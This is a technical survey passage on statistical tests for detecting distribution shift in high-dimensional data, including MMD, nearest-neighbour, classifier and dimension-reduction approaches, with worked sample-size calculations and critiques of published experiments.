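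The argument assumes that the mean shifts by a known distance in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. The likelihood ratio averaged over all directions depends only on the distance between the window means and increases with it. The best test for a random direction therefore raises an alarm when that distance is large. Its power is the same in every direction. No other test can have higher power in every direction, because it would then have higher average power than the best test.

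For large d, this limit and the power of the squared-distance test agree even in their constants.

Liu and colleagues give the corresponding limit for a change at an unknown time. For t observations before the change and n − t after it, they define an effective sample size of t(n − t)/n. With 10,000 observations before and 100 after, the effective sample size is 99, so a longer reference period would hardly help. For dense changes and large n, a shift becomes detectable when its squared length times the effective sample size exceeds 2√(d log log n). With d = 1,000 coordinates and n = 1,000,000 observations, this threshold is about 102.

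### The limit when few coordinates move

A sparse shift, which affects far fewer than √d coordinates, is easier to detect because the operator can ignore coordinates that show no sign of change. Ingster worked out how large such a shift must be to be detected. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) restates the result in a form that is easy to compare with practical tests.

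They consider d independent coordinates, of which about d^(1−β) have moved, with β between ½ and 1. Each moved coordinate has an expected difference of √(2r log d) standard deviations, where r now measures the strength of the signal. As d grows, detection is possible if r is above a boundary and impossible if it is below:

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

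The second formula gives the boundary for the largest-coordinate test throughout. The test is therefore optimal when fewer than about d^(1/4) coordinates move, but not when the number lies between d^(1/4) and √d. With d = 10,000 and 40 moved coordinates, the optimal boundary is a difference of 1.36 standard deviations per coordinate, and the largest-coordinate test's is 1.58. If each coordinate moves by half a standard deviation, these correspond to windows of about 15 and 20 observations. Both window sizes come from a limit as d grows, so they are only a guide at a given d.

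Donoho and Jin show that a statistic called higher criticism, which John Tukey named, reaches the optimal boundary without knowing how many coordinates moved or how far. It compares the number of significant coordinates with the number expected by chance at many significance levels, and keeps the largest standardised excess. If 25 of 1,000 coordinates differ at the 1% level, where chance would produce 10, the excess is 4.8 standard deviations. This is strong evidence of a change even if no single coordinate would trigger an alarm.

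In small-sample simulations, Chen and Qin compared their sum-based test with separate tests of each coordinate. The data had 1,000 independent coordinates, some of which they shifted by 0.93 standard deviations. With a sparse shift of six coordinates and 30 observations per window, the separate tests had 84% power and the sum-based test had 41%. With a denser shift of 22 coordinates and 10 observations per window, the separate tests had 17% power and the sum-based test had 55%. Chen and Qin describe their test as more powerful than separate tests even for sparse changes, but the six-coordinate result contradicts this.

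An operator who does not know how many coordinates will move can use the adaptive test of Liu and colleagues. The test adds up squared differences only for coordinates that pass a cutoff. It repeats this with cutoffs suited to 1, 2, 4, 8 and more moved coordinates, and once with no cutoff, which makes nine versions of the sum for 10,000 coordinates and a million observations. The combined test attains the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, however many coordinates move.

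The boundary between sparse and dense changes also appears when the input distribution stays the same but the relation between inputs and answers changes. *Covariance scanning for adaptively optimal change point detection in high-dimensional linear models* (2025) proves a lower bound for changes in regression coefficients. When the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the boundary is again at about √(d log log n) changed coefficients.

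### Heavy tails and correlated observations

The slow growth of the largest-coordinate row in the first table depends on Gaussian tails. If single observations can be extreme, some of the d coordinates will show a large difference by chance, and the operator has to raise the threshold a lot. *Robust mean change point testing in high-dimensional data with heavy tails* (2023) proves that when tails are heavy enough, roughly with only two to four finite moments, a sparse change is as hard to detect as a dense one. Sparsity may therefore help much less with data such as hospital bills or response times than the Gaussian theory suggests.

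Correlation between successive observations is a greater danger for the squared distance. Suppose d = 1,000 and each observation's correlations with the others in its window add up to 0.1, perhaps because some patients have several X-rays on the same day. The window means then vary more than the operator assumes, and the average of D rises from 1,000 to about 1,100. The threshold for independent data is 1,075, so about 70% of windows would trigger a false alarm. A permutation test that shuffles individual observations would not fix this, because shuffling destroys the correlation.

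Liu and colleagues prove that this problem is partly unavoidable. If the operator knows only that the correlations add up to at most B, the squared length of the smallest detectable shift gains a term proportional to B × d, which for a fixed B soon exceeds √d as d grows. The average log-likelihood does not have this bias, because correlation between observations changes its variance but not its expected value. An operator who uses the squared distance can remove much of the bias by measuring D between pairs of windows from a long stable period, keeping the observations in their original order.

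## Kernel, distance, nearest-neighbour and classifier tests for changes of unknown form

The tests in the previous section detect shifts in the mean. But a sensor can become noisier, or two independent measurements can become correlated, without changing any mean. An operator who cannot predict the form of a change may want a test that can detect any difference between the two distributions. Such tests exist, but in many dimensions they need anywhere from a few dozen observations to more than anyone could collect.

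### What a guarantee against every change costs

The exponential rate in the first section applied to densities with a bounded slope. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a more general version, which extends a one-dimensional result by Yuri Ingster. It covers densities on a cube with sides of length 1 and measures a change by the same ε (the square root of the integrated squared difference), but it also depends on the densities' smoothness, s. A density with s = 1 has a bounded slope, one with s = 2 has a slope that itself changes at a bounded rate, and higher values of s limit higher derivatives in the same way. In the worst case, the best possible test needs a number of observations of the order of

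n ≈ (1/ε)^(2 + d/(2s)).

The table uses ε = 0.1, the size of the change when a density of 1 everywhere becomes 0.9 in half of the cube and 1.1 in the other half. It leaves out constants, which depend on d and s.

| Smoothness | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10⁵² |
| s = 2 | 320 | 32,000 | 10²⁷ |
| s = 25 | 110 | 160 | 10,000 |

For any fixed smoothness s, the requirement grows exponentially with the dimension d. It stays manageable only if s increases with d, and there is little reason to expect the density of images or patient records to have 24 well-behaved derivatives.

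A simple test attains this rate. It divides each axis into (1/ε)^(1/s) equal parts, counts each window's observations in every box, and sums the squared differences between the counts. With d = 10 and s = 1, there are ten billion boxes and ten million observations per window. Nearly all the boxes are empty, but each window contains 50 trillion pairs, about 5,000 of which share a box. In effect, the test compares how often two observations from the same window share a box with how often two from different windows do.

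The exponent follows from the √d rule for mean shifts. The share of observations in each box acts as a coordinate, and the change moves these shares in an unknown direction. There are (1/ε)^(d/s) boxes, so detecting the change takes about √(number of boxes)/ε² observations, which is the formula above. The proof of the lower bound constructs this case by adding a small ripple with a random sign to the density in each box.

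A new scanner is unlikely to produce a random pattern of ripples. Earlier papers showed that, in any fixed dimension, several general tests need only about 1/ε² observations if the change shrinks but keeps the same pattern. Arias-Castro and colleagues object that this analysis hides the curse of dimensionality, because there is no reason to single out one pattern when both distributions are unknown. Their result means no monitor can be guaranteed to catch every change of a given size in 100 dimensions. It doesn't predict how much data detecting a particular fault requires, which can be far less.

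### How maximum mean discrepancy works

The box test counts two observations as similar if they share a box and as unrelated otherwise. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a graded similarity, called a kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2γ²)),

which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as their distance grows beyond the bandwidth, γ. For reference observations x and recent observations y, the estimate of squared MMD is

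(average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over i ≠ j) + (average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over i ≠ j) − 2 × (average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ)).

If nothing has changed, observations from different windows are on average as similar as observations from the same window, and the test statistic's expected value is zero. With a Gaussian kernel of any fixed bandwidth, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The test has four steps:

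1. Set the bandwidth, commonly to the median distance between pairs in the pooled data. This choice is called the median heuristic.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair. Two windows of 250 observations contain 124,750 pairs.
3. Compute the estimate above.
4. Set the threshold with a permutation test, using the stored similarities again for each shuffle, and raise an alarm if the estimate exceeds it.

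The closely related energy distance uses ordinary distances instead of similarities. It is twice the average distance between points in different windows, minus the average distance between points in the first window and the same average for the second.

### Accurate estimates can still miss a change

The error in estimating squared MMD has an upper bound that shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend on the dimension d. Reddi and colleagues point out that this bound concerns estimation, whereas monitoring requires distinguishing a small positive value from zero. The bound therefore does not show that MMD tests work equally well at every d, though it may have encouraged that belief.

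They calculated how small that value is. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and a mean shift of length Δ, squared MMD is approximately

Δ² / [γ² (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)].

The median distance between points grows in proportion to √d. If the kernel bandwidth γ is set to √d, a shift of Δ standard deviations produces a squared MMD of about Δ²/(e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718. For a shift of one standard deviation, this is 0.0036 at d = 100 and 0.0004 at d = 1,000. An estimate of zero at d = 1,000 would therefore be accurate to three decimal places but miss the shift. If the bandwidth stays at γ = 1, squared MMD shrinks exponentially with d, to about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ at d = 100.

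The relation is reversed for the mean of a Gaussian, where estimating the whole mean accurately takes more data than testing whether it is zero. Reddi and colleagues suggest that this familiar case misled people about MMD.

However, a shift with a small MMD can still be detectable, because the noise also shrinks. At d = 100, with the median bandwidth and 81 observations per window, the estimate of squared MMD has a standard deviation of about 0.001 when nothing has changed. The same shift gives a squared MMD of about 0.003, nearly three standard deviations above zero. As d grows, squared MMD falls as 1/d and its noise as 1/√d, so the signal measured in standard deviations falls only as 1/√d, as it does for the squared distance between window means.

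Reddi and colleagues also describe a case in which the median heuristic fails. With Laplace-distributed data and a kernel of the form exp(−distance/γ), the heuristic made MMD exponentially small, while a bandwidth proportional to d did not. That kernel's distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, which grows as d, but they set the bandwidth from the Euclidean distance, which grows as √d. An operator can avoid the problem by taking the median of the distance the kernel uses.

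### Why MMD matches tests designed for mean shifts

In a 2015 follow-up, Ramdas and colleagues prove that when n and d are both large, MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the energy distance have the same power against mean shifts as the test of Chen and Qin. They call this a free lunch, because Chen and Qin's test detects only shifts in the mean. They also prove that this power doesn't depend on the bandwidth, as long as the bandwidth is larger than the median heuristic's choice.

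This happens because distances in many dimensions vary little relative to their average. When d = 100, the squared distance between two standard Gaussian observations averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Over such a narrow range, a kernel with a wide bandwidth is approximately linear in the squared distance, a − b|x − y|². Expanding the square gives |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. The terms |x|² and |y|² cancel in the formula for MMD, leaving a constant multiple of Chen and Qin's statistic.

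According to the exact Gaussian formulas for d = 100, halving the median bandwidth reduces the signal-to-noise ratio for a mean shift by only about 3%. Using a quarter of the median reduces it by a third, and using an eighth reduces it more than thirtyfold. The median is therefore a reasonable default for mean shifts, and a bandwidth that is too large is much safer than one that is too small.

### Changes that MMD misses in high dimensions

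The same cancellation makes MMD insensitive to other changes. If the kernel were linear in squared distance, MMD would respond only to changes in the mean. Its sensitivity to changes in spread, correlation and shape comes from the kernel's curvature, which matters less as d grows.

The next table gives approximate window sizes for three changes to 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, each with an sKL of 1. These sizes are for the median bandwidth, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

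| Change | MMD | A test aimed at that change |
|---|---|---|
| The mean shifts by one standard deviation | 81 | 81 (squared distance between means) |
| Every standard deviation rises by 7.3% | 280 | 13 (average log-likelihood) |
| The correlation of two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.71 | 29,000 | 75 (largest change in any pairwise correlation) |

To detect the change in correlation, MMD needs about 1,100 observations per window at d = 10, and this number grows roughly as d^1.5. The test in the last column compares all 4,950 correlations and raises its threshold to account for the number of comparisons. MMD is still a useful compromise for detecting the first two changes, since the average log-likelihood needs 2,500 observations to detect the mean shift.

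Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove a general version of this limitation. They consider two windows of n observations each, where the dimension d grows faster than n and the coordinates are only weakly dependent. In this setting, MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel and the energy distance mainly detect differences in the coordinates' means and in their total variance. If the squared mean shift and the difference in total variance are both small compared with √d/n, the power of these tests falls to the false-alarm rate as n and d grow.

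They also studied an energy distance based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences. It is the sum of the energy distances of the individual coordinates, so it can detect a change in the shape of a coordinate's distribution even if the mean and variance stay the same. In simulations with 500 coordinates and samples of 70 and 30 observations, they replaced standard Gaussian coordinates with ones that took only the values −1 and 1. Of the tests they compared, only this version gained power as more coordinates changed.

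None of these tests reliably detects a change in how coordinates relate to each other when d is much larger than n. In one of Zhu and Shao's simulations, each coordinate was a fair coin flip before the change, and afterwards up to half of the coordinates were exact copies of others. Every distance-based test they tried had low power, although comparing a copied coordinate with its original would have revealed the change.

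More data can restore MMD's power. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, prove this for a version that divides the estimate by its standard deviation and takes its threshold from the Gaussian distribution, which avoids the shuffling. They give sample sizes that are enough for power to approach 100%:

| What differs | Sample size that is enough |
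|---|---|
| Squared mean shift or total variance, by an amount proportional to d | Any size that grows without limit |
| Squared mean shift and total variance, each by an amount proportional to √d | Grows faster than d |
| Only variances and correlations, with the overall difference proportional to d^(1/4) | Grows faster than d² |
| Only features beyond means, variances and correlations, such as skewness | Grows faster than a power of d between 3 and 5 |

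These results apply when the sample is much larger than the dimension, so they don't contradict those of Zhu and Shao. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the real requirements may be lower. The proofs also assume that coordinates far enough apart are independent, and that averages of powers up to the 128th stay bounded. Embeddings from a neural network may satisfy neither assumption.

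### Match the bandwidth to the scale of the change

A wide bandwidth works well for detecting a mean shift but can miss fine-scale changes. Suppose a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 10 and a software update starts rounding them to whole numbers. Their mean and spread hardly change, but the readings now fall on points one unit apart.

Reddi and colleagues give a formula that shows how MMD responds to such a pattern. Squared MMD is a weighted sum, over all frequencies, of the squared difference between the two distributions' Fourier transforms. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth γ, the weight on a pattern that repeats every λ units is proportional to exp(−2π²γ²/λ²). A pattern with λ = 1 has 0.29 times the weight of very slow variation if γ = 0.25, but only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times if γ = 1. The median heuristic would give a bandwidth of about 9.5 here, which would make the weight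 effectively zero.

The bandwidth should therefore be smaller than the pattern the operator wants to detect. In many dimensions, this conflicts with the need for a wide bandwidth, because a narrow kernel gives almost every pair of observations a similarity near zero. An operator who worries about rounding can apply a narrow kernel to each coordinate separately and a wide one to the whole vector, adjusting the thresholds for the number of tests.

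The same approach works when the scale of the change is unknown. Arias-Castro and colleagues run their box test with 2, 4, 8 and more divisions per axis and raise an alarm if any version exceeds its threshold. By their bound, not knowing the smoothness raises the smallest detectable ε by a factor of at most about √(log n), or roughly 4 for ten million observations, which is small compared with the increase from using the wrong scale.

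### Nearest-neighbour tests

Another kind of test pools the two windows and finds the nearest neighbours of each observation. If the distributions differ, these neighbours tend to come from the observation's own window instead of being a random mixture of old and new. In 1988, Norbert Henze proposed counting the same-window neighbours of the observations in both windows.

In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) count same-window neighbours only for reference observations. With one neighbour per observation and 250 observations in each window, the expected count without a change is 250 × 249/499, or about 125. Their test raises an alarm if the count is much higher. It needs less computation than MMD, which ran out of graphics-card memory at smaller sample sizes in their timing experiments.

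Zakharov and colleagues compared the tests on Gaussian data with 2 to 2,500 dimensions and 250 observations per window. For a mean shift of fixed length, MMD and Hotelling's test had the highest power, and ASK-NN had some power but did not beat the alternatives. ASK-NN's result is unsurprising, because a shift of one standard deviation adds only 1 to the average squared distance between old and new observations. In 100 dimensions, that squared distance already has a standard deviation of about 28, so the shift rarely changes which observation is nearest. They do not explain how they computed Hotelling's statistic above 498 dimensions, where the ordinary version is undefined.

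When every coordinate became more variable, ASK-NN had the highest power, MMD came second, and Henze's test lost almost all its power. Henze's test adds the number of old observations whose nearest neighbour is old to the number of new observations whose nearest neighbour is new. If each coordinate's standard deviation rises from 1 to σ in d dimensions, the average squared distance is 2d between two old observations, (1 + σ²)d between an old and a new one, and 2σ²d between two new ones. When d is large, squared distances stay close to these averages, so nearly every observation has an old nearest neighbour. The first count then rises from 125 towards 250 while the second falls from 125 towards zero, so their sum barely changes.

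The same geometry can make ASK-NN miss a drop in variability. If the new data are less variable, nearly every observation has a nearest neighbour from the new data, and the reference count falls towards zero. A test that raises an alarm only for high counts will miss this, as a one-sided log-likelihood monitor does. Raising an alarm for unusually low counts as well would fix the problem. Zakharov and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dimension, ASK-NN eventually detects any change as the sample grows, but they tried only values of σ from 1 to 10, and 250 observations in 2,500 dimensions are far from that limit.

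ASK-NN had high power at every dimension, but the change affected all coordinates by the same factor, so sKL grew in proportion to d. The result therefore doesn't show that dimension is harmless either.

The methods were also tested on whether they could distinguish embeddings of human-written abstracts from embeddings of abstracts written by GPT-4. ASK-NN's theoretical threshold gave unreliable false-alarm rates on these data, while a threshold computed by shuffling the labels kept them close to 5%. An operator who monitors embeddings should therefore set the threshold by shuffling labels.

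### Train a classifier to tell old data from new

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell recent inputs from reference inputs. The operator labels reference inputs "old" and recent inputs "new", trains a classifier on half of each window, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distribution hasn't changed and the windows are the same size, the expected accuracy is 50% however complex the classifier is, because the held-out inputs contain no information about their labels. Accuracy well above 50% is evidence of a change.

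The accuracy also says something about the size of the change. Suppose the classifier labels every input in some region A as new. If A has probability P(A) before the change and Q(A) after it, the expected accuracy is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all regions A, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. An accuracy of 60% on a large held-out sample therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.2. TV can still be above zero when accuracy is 50%, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

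For a mean shift of one standard deviation, TV is 0.38 and the best accuracy is 69%, whatever the dimension. If the operator already had the best classifier, about 20 held-out observations per window would be enough for 80% power. The projection test in the previous section needs 13 because it uses each observation's distance from the boundary, while accuracy depends only on which side the observation falls.

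Learning the classifier requires more data. Suppose the operator knows that the coordinates are independent with equal variance, and uses the difference between the two training means as the direction for a linear classifier. With half of each window used for training, this method needs about 70 observations per window at d = 10, 150 at d = 100 and 410 at d = 1,000. A test based on the squared distance between window means needs 33, 81 and 233. Both requirements grow as √d, but the classifier needs roughly twice as much data because it splits the sample and then records only whether each held-out observation was classified correctly.

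Training a classifier is worthwhile when it suits the structure of the change. If only one of 1,000 coordinates moves, the operator can use the training half of the data to choose the coordinate with the largest difference and the other half to test it. This takes about 80 observations per window, compared with 233 for the squared distance and 48 for the largest-coordinate test, which uses all the data both to choose the coordinate and to test it.

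The advantage can be larger for changes that MMD hardly detects. In the coin-flip example, a classifier given the products of pairs of coordinates could learn that certain pairs now always agree, while a linear classifier on the raw coordinates would learn almost nothing. A classifier test can therefore detect only the kinds of change that its classifier can learn, and a flexible classifier may need more training data than a recent window contains.

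### Data on or near a low-dimensional surface

Some general tests benefit when the data have few directions of variation. If all observations lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace of the space of million-pixel images, the Euclidean distances between them are the same as if each were described by ten coordinates within that subspace. A test that uses only these distances, such as MMD with a Gaussian kernel, therefore gives the same result as it would with the ten coordinates, even if the operator doesn't know about the subspace.

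The box test also adapts to data on a curved surface, because boxes that the surface doesn't cross contain no observations and add nothing to the sum. The best box size depends on the surface's dimension, which the operator rarely knows. Arias-Castro and colleagues state that running the test at several box sizes also solves this problem, but they leave the proof to the reader. They don't analyse the case where the old and new data lie on different surfaces, which they expect to need more specialised tests.

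Real data usually lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. Suppose images vary along ten directions with variance 1, and each of a million pixels also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise has a total variance of 100, ten times that of the real variation. But the power of a wide-bandwidth MMD test against a mean shift depends on the sum of the squared variances, which the noise raises only from 10 to about 10.01. The noise therefore barely increases the amount of data the test needs to detect a shift along one of the ten directions.

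A change in the correlation between two of the ten directions takes more data to detect. The noise raises the typical squared distance between images from 20 to 220, which widens the median bandwidth. This makes the kernel closer to linear, and MMD needs about ten times as much data to detect the new correlation.

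## Reduce the dimension before testing, and what each reduction can miss

The squared-distance test needs 233 observations per window to detect a mean shift of one standard deviation in an unknown direction in 1,000 dimensions, but only 33 in 10 dimensions. An operator can therefore use much less data by converting each input to a shorter list of numbers before the test. The conversion removes noise from directions in which nothing has changed, but it can also remove the change itself, in which case more data will not help.

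### Changes that disappear in the reduction

As mentioned in the first section, Song showed that no test can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the test's input unaltered. To prove this, let R be a fixed rule that turns each observation x into a shorter list, R(x). The original observations are independent and R is applied to each one separately, so the reduced observations are independent too. If R(x) also has the same distribution before and after the change, the whole reduced sequence has the same distribution as it would have without a change. The same is true of every statistic computed from that sequence, so the change does not affect the probability of an alarm.

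For example, suppose a monitor keeps only the sum of the earlier pair of measurements, which each have standard deviation 1 and have correlation 0.9. A fault that raises the first measurement by 1 and lowers the second by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm only 5% of the time, however many observations it collects. The same fault shifts the difference between the measurements by 4.5 of its standard deviations, so a monitor that kept the difference would almost certainly detect the fault from a single observation.

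In *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of reductions for image data, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) accept that such cases are trivial to construct but speculate that they are very rare unless someone is trying to evade the monitor. Exact cancellation probably is rare, but a reduction that keeps 1% of a shift's squared length is nearly as bad, because the test then needs 100 times as many observations as it would if the reduction kept the whole shift.

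### How much of the shift has to survive

For independent coordinates with equal variance, the squared-distance test's signal for a small mean shift is about nΔ²/√(8d) standard deviations, as before. If a reduction to k coordinates keeps a share f of Δ², the signal becomes nfΔ²/√(8k), which is f√(d/k) times the original. The reduction helps this test only if f exceeds √(k/d). For example, reducing the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph to 32 helps only if the reduction keeps more than about 10% of Δ².

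A random projection, which replaces the d coordinates with k randomly weighted sums of them, weakens the test because it keeps too little of the shift. The k random directions can be extended to a full set of d perpendicular ones. The squared lengths of the shift along all d directions add up to Δ², and by symmetry each averages Δ²/d. The k directions kept therefore contain kΔ²/d on average, a share of k/d. This is always less than the √(k/d) needed to keep the test as strong, so the operator needs roughly √(d/k) times as many observations.

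The table shows how many observations each window needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, starting from 1,000 coordinates and a shift of one standard deviation. The last column assumes that exactly the average share survives.

| Coordinates kept | If the whole shift survives | After a random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 233 | 233 |
| 100 | 81 | about 810 |
| 32 | 50 | about 1,600 |
| 10 | 33 | about 3,300 |

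A random projection is even less suitable if the shift affects only one coordinate. Testing the original coordinates separately would take 48 observations to detect the shift, but the projection spreads it over all k outputs. The share of the shift that survives also varies between projections. With k = 10, its standard deviation is almost half its average, so an operator who keeps using a single projection may have one that preserves much less of the shift than average.

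Random projections are popular because they take little compute and, after rescaling, roughly preserve the distances between observations. They can also make some tests usable in high dimensions. Hotelling's test, for example, can't be used with 1,000 coordinates and windows of 500. A random projection to 499 coordinates keeps about half of Δ² and gives the test about 80% power against the same shift.

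### Leading principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in the reference data and orders them by variance. People usually keep only the first few, which works well if inputs change along directions in which they already vary a lot.

In the earlier example of 10,000 equally correlated pixels, the leading component is overall brightness. If a new camera brightens every pixel, monitoring only this component takes about as few images to detect the change as the unwhitened test of all the pixels. If the camera instead brightens half the pixels and darkens the other half by the same amount, the leading component does not change.

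A test that does not whiten the data gains little from this reduction, because low-variance directions barely add to its noise or its effective dimension. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates and eigenvalues of 1/j, keeping only the first 32 components reduces the noise in the squared distance by only about 1%. Keeping only the leading components is more useful for tests that whiten the data or check each coordinate separately.

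### Low-variance components

*PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data* (Kuncheva and Faithfull, 2014) took the opposite approach. It used a two-variable example to argue that the components with the least variance are the most useful for detecting changes, according to *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (Tveten and Glad, 2019).

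For the pair of measurements with correlation 0.9, the sum is the high-variance component and the difference is the low-variance one. If only the first measurement rises by 1, the sum moves by 0.5 of its standard deviations and the difference by 2.2 of its own. With a long reference sample, the operator needs 24 observations to detect the rise from the sum but only two from the difference. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the variance of the difference doubles, while the variance of the sum falls by only 5%.

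However, if both measurements rise by the same amount, their difference stays the same and only their sum reveals the shift. Tveten and Glad describe Tveten's earlier results for two Gaussian variables. The low-variance component responds more strongly when one mean changes, one variance increases, or the correlation changes. When one variance decreases, the high-variance component responds more strongly unless the correlation is above about 0.87. When both means or both variances change, either component can respond more strongly.

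Tveten and Glad turn this into a procedure for choosing components, which they call tailored PCA:

1. Standardise the training data and compute its principal components.
2. Simulate many changes of the kinds that matter to the operator, such as shifts in a few means or a loss of correlation.
3. For each simulated change, find the component whose distribution changes most.
4. Rank the components by how often they come out on top, and keep them in that order until they account for a chosen share of the simulated changes.

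In a test on 20 correlated coordinates with 10,000 simulated changes, each affecting at most half of the coordinates, the procedure kept only a few of the lowest-variance components, even with a cutoff close to 100%. Monitoring the means and variances of these components can also reveal changes in correlation, which the same statistic misses when applied to the original coordinates one at a time.

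Low-variance components are hard to estimate from a short reference period. If the true variance is the same in every direction and there are four training observations per coordinate, the smallest sample variance is only about a quarter of the true one. New data would then look about four times as variable as expected along that component, which would cause false alarms without a correction. Tveten and Glad include the estimation error when they set the threshold. In raw images, some low-variance directions may also be unimportant. If the corner pixels are always black, a speck of dust in one corner could trigger an alarm.

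### Autoencoders and embeddings

Principal components are weighted sums of the inputs, so they describe curved patterns inefficiently. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input to a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from that list. The monitor uses the short list. Training favours features that improve the reconstruction, such as large shapes, so the list may omit a faint texture or a small mark even if nothing else has changed.

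An embedding is the list of values in one of a network's inner layers, often the last layer before the output. It keeps the information the network needed for its training task. Embeddings from an image classifier are useful for detecting changes in content, such as new kinds of object, but training can make them insensitive to lighting or position. They typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so they reduce the noise from dimension much less than a list of ten numbers would.

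### The model's own output probabilities

A classifier already reduces each input to one probability per class. Black box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, tests whether the distribution of these outputs has changed. The operator does not need to train another model or know how the classifier works.

This method has good theoretical support under label shift, where the class proportions change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of patients with a disease and 90% of those without it. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 20%, the share of positive predictions rises from 18% to 26%. About 330 images per window are enough to detect this, regardless of the number of pixels.

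The classifier's errors shrink the change from ten percentage points to eight. If the classifier guessed at random, the share of positive predictions would not change at all. With more than two classes, any change in the class frequencies changes the frequencies of the predictions if the confusion matrix has an inverse. This matrix lists how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class.

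No such guarantee exists for other kinds of change. If a new scanner degrades the images and the model produces more false positives and more false negatives, the distribution of its outputs could stay the same even though its accuracy falls.

### Detection rates in Failing Loudly

Rabanser and colleagues compared these reductions on MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. They reduced the images to 32 coordinates with PCA, random projections and autoencoders, and to ten with a classifier's output probabilities. They also tested the predicted class alone and ran a classifier two-sample test, using what they call a domain classifier.

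The experiments used ten types of shift: three strengths of Gaussian noise, three strengths of rotation, translation and zoom, adversarial changes designed to fool the classifier, the removal of images from one class, and two combinations of image and class changes. Each type affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. With five random splits of each dataset, there were 300 comparisons at each sample size tested, from 10 to 10,000.

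For most representations, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every coordinate, dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of coordinates. They also tried MMD on samples of up to 1,000 points. The table shows the share of shifts detected.

| Representation | Separate tests, 100 samples | Separate tests, 10,000 samples | MMD, 100 samples | MMD, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
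| PCA | 36% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

A single test on the predicted class detected 22% of shifts with 100 images and 57% with 10,000, so the probabilities contain useful information that the predicted class discards. The domain classifier detected 21% and 67% at those sizes. It sets aside half of each sample for training, which is a serious handicap when there are only 100 images.

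The output probabilities did best with separate tests, but their lead over raw pixels does not measure the effect of dimension. The experiments did not hold the size of the changes fixed as dimension grew, and the same rotation or noise can produce a different sKL in 784 dimensions than in 3,072. The representations also contain different information. PCA cut the number of coordinates by a factor of 24 on MNIST and 96 on CIFAR-10, yet with 100 samples it did no better than raw pixels, so having fewer coordinates is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of the classifier's outputs.

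With 10,000 samples, tests on PCA-reduced data detected fewer shifts than tests on raw pixels. This would be expected if some shifts lay mostly in the components PCA discarded, since more samples cannot restore what was discarded. MMD did slightly better with an untrained autoencoder, which is essentially a random nonlinear projection, than with a trained one.

Detection rates varied widely with the type and strength of the shift. With 100 samples, tests on the output probabilities detected 70% of the strongest image transformations, 63% of the strongest noise shifts and 3% of the weakest noise shifts. Even with 10,000 samples, they detected only 10% of the weakest noise shifts.

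Removing images from one class is a label shift, and theory supports using the classifier's outputs to detect this kind of shift. But the tests detected only 7% of these changes with 100 samples and 70% with 10,000. The theory guarantees a change in the outputs but not its size. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%. Detecting that drop would take about 13,000 images per window, even with a perfect classifier.

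### Outputs and embeddings on ImageNet

Which representation detects shift better can depend on the test. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compared the output probabilities and embeddings of networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The experiments used 49,000 reference images, windows of 10 to 1,000 images, and shifts that included noise, rotation, zoom and hard-to-classify natural images.

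With the ResNet50 network and windows of 100, separate tests had an AUC of 0.89 on the outputs and 0.75 on the embeddings. MMD had an AUC of 0.73 on the outputs and 0.83 on the embeddings. The embeddings have 2,048 coordinates and the outputs have 1,000, so separate tests need nearly the same threshold for both. The gap between the separate tests' two AUCs probably depends more on where the changes appear than on the number of coordinates.

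Bar-Shalom and colleagues also proposed a detector that keeps one number per image, the classifier's confidence. It measures the share of images above each of ten confidence levels and raises an alarm if too few exceed them. With windows of 50 images, its AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the best of the other tests on the same network. The reduction suits the shifts in this experiment, most of which could be expected to lower a classifier's confidence. It would miss a change that made the model more confident, such as a stream of unusually easy images, because the alarm responds only to a fall in confidence.

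### Per-feature and joint tests on e-commerce data

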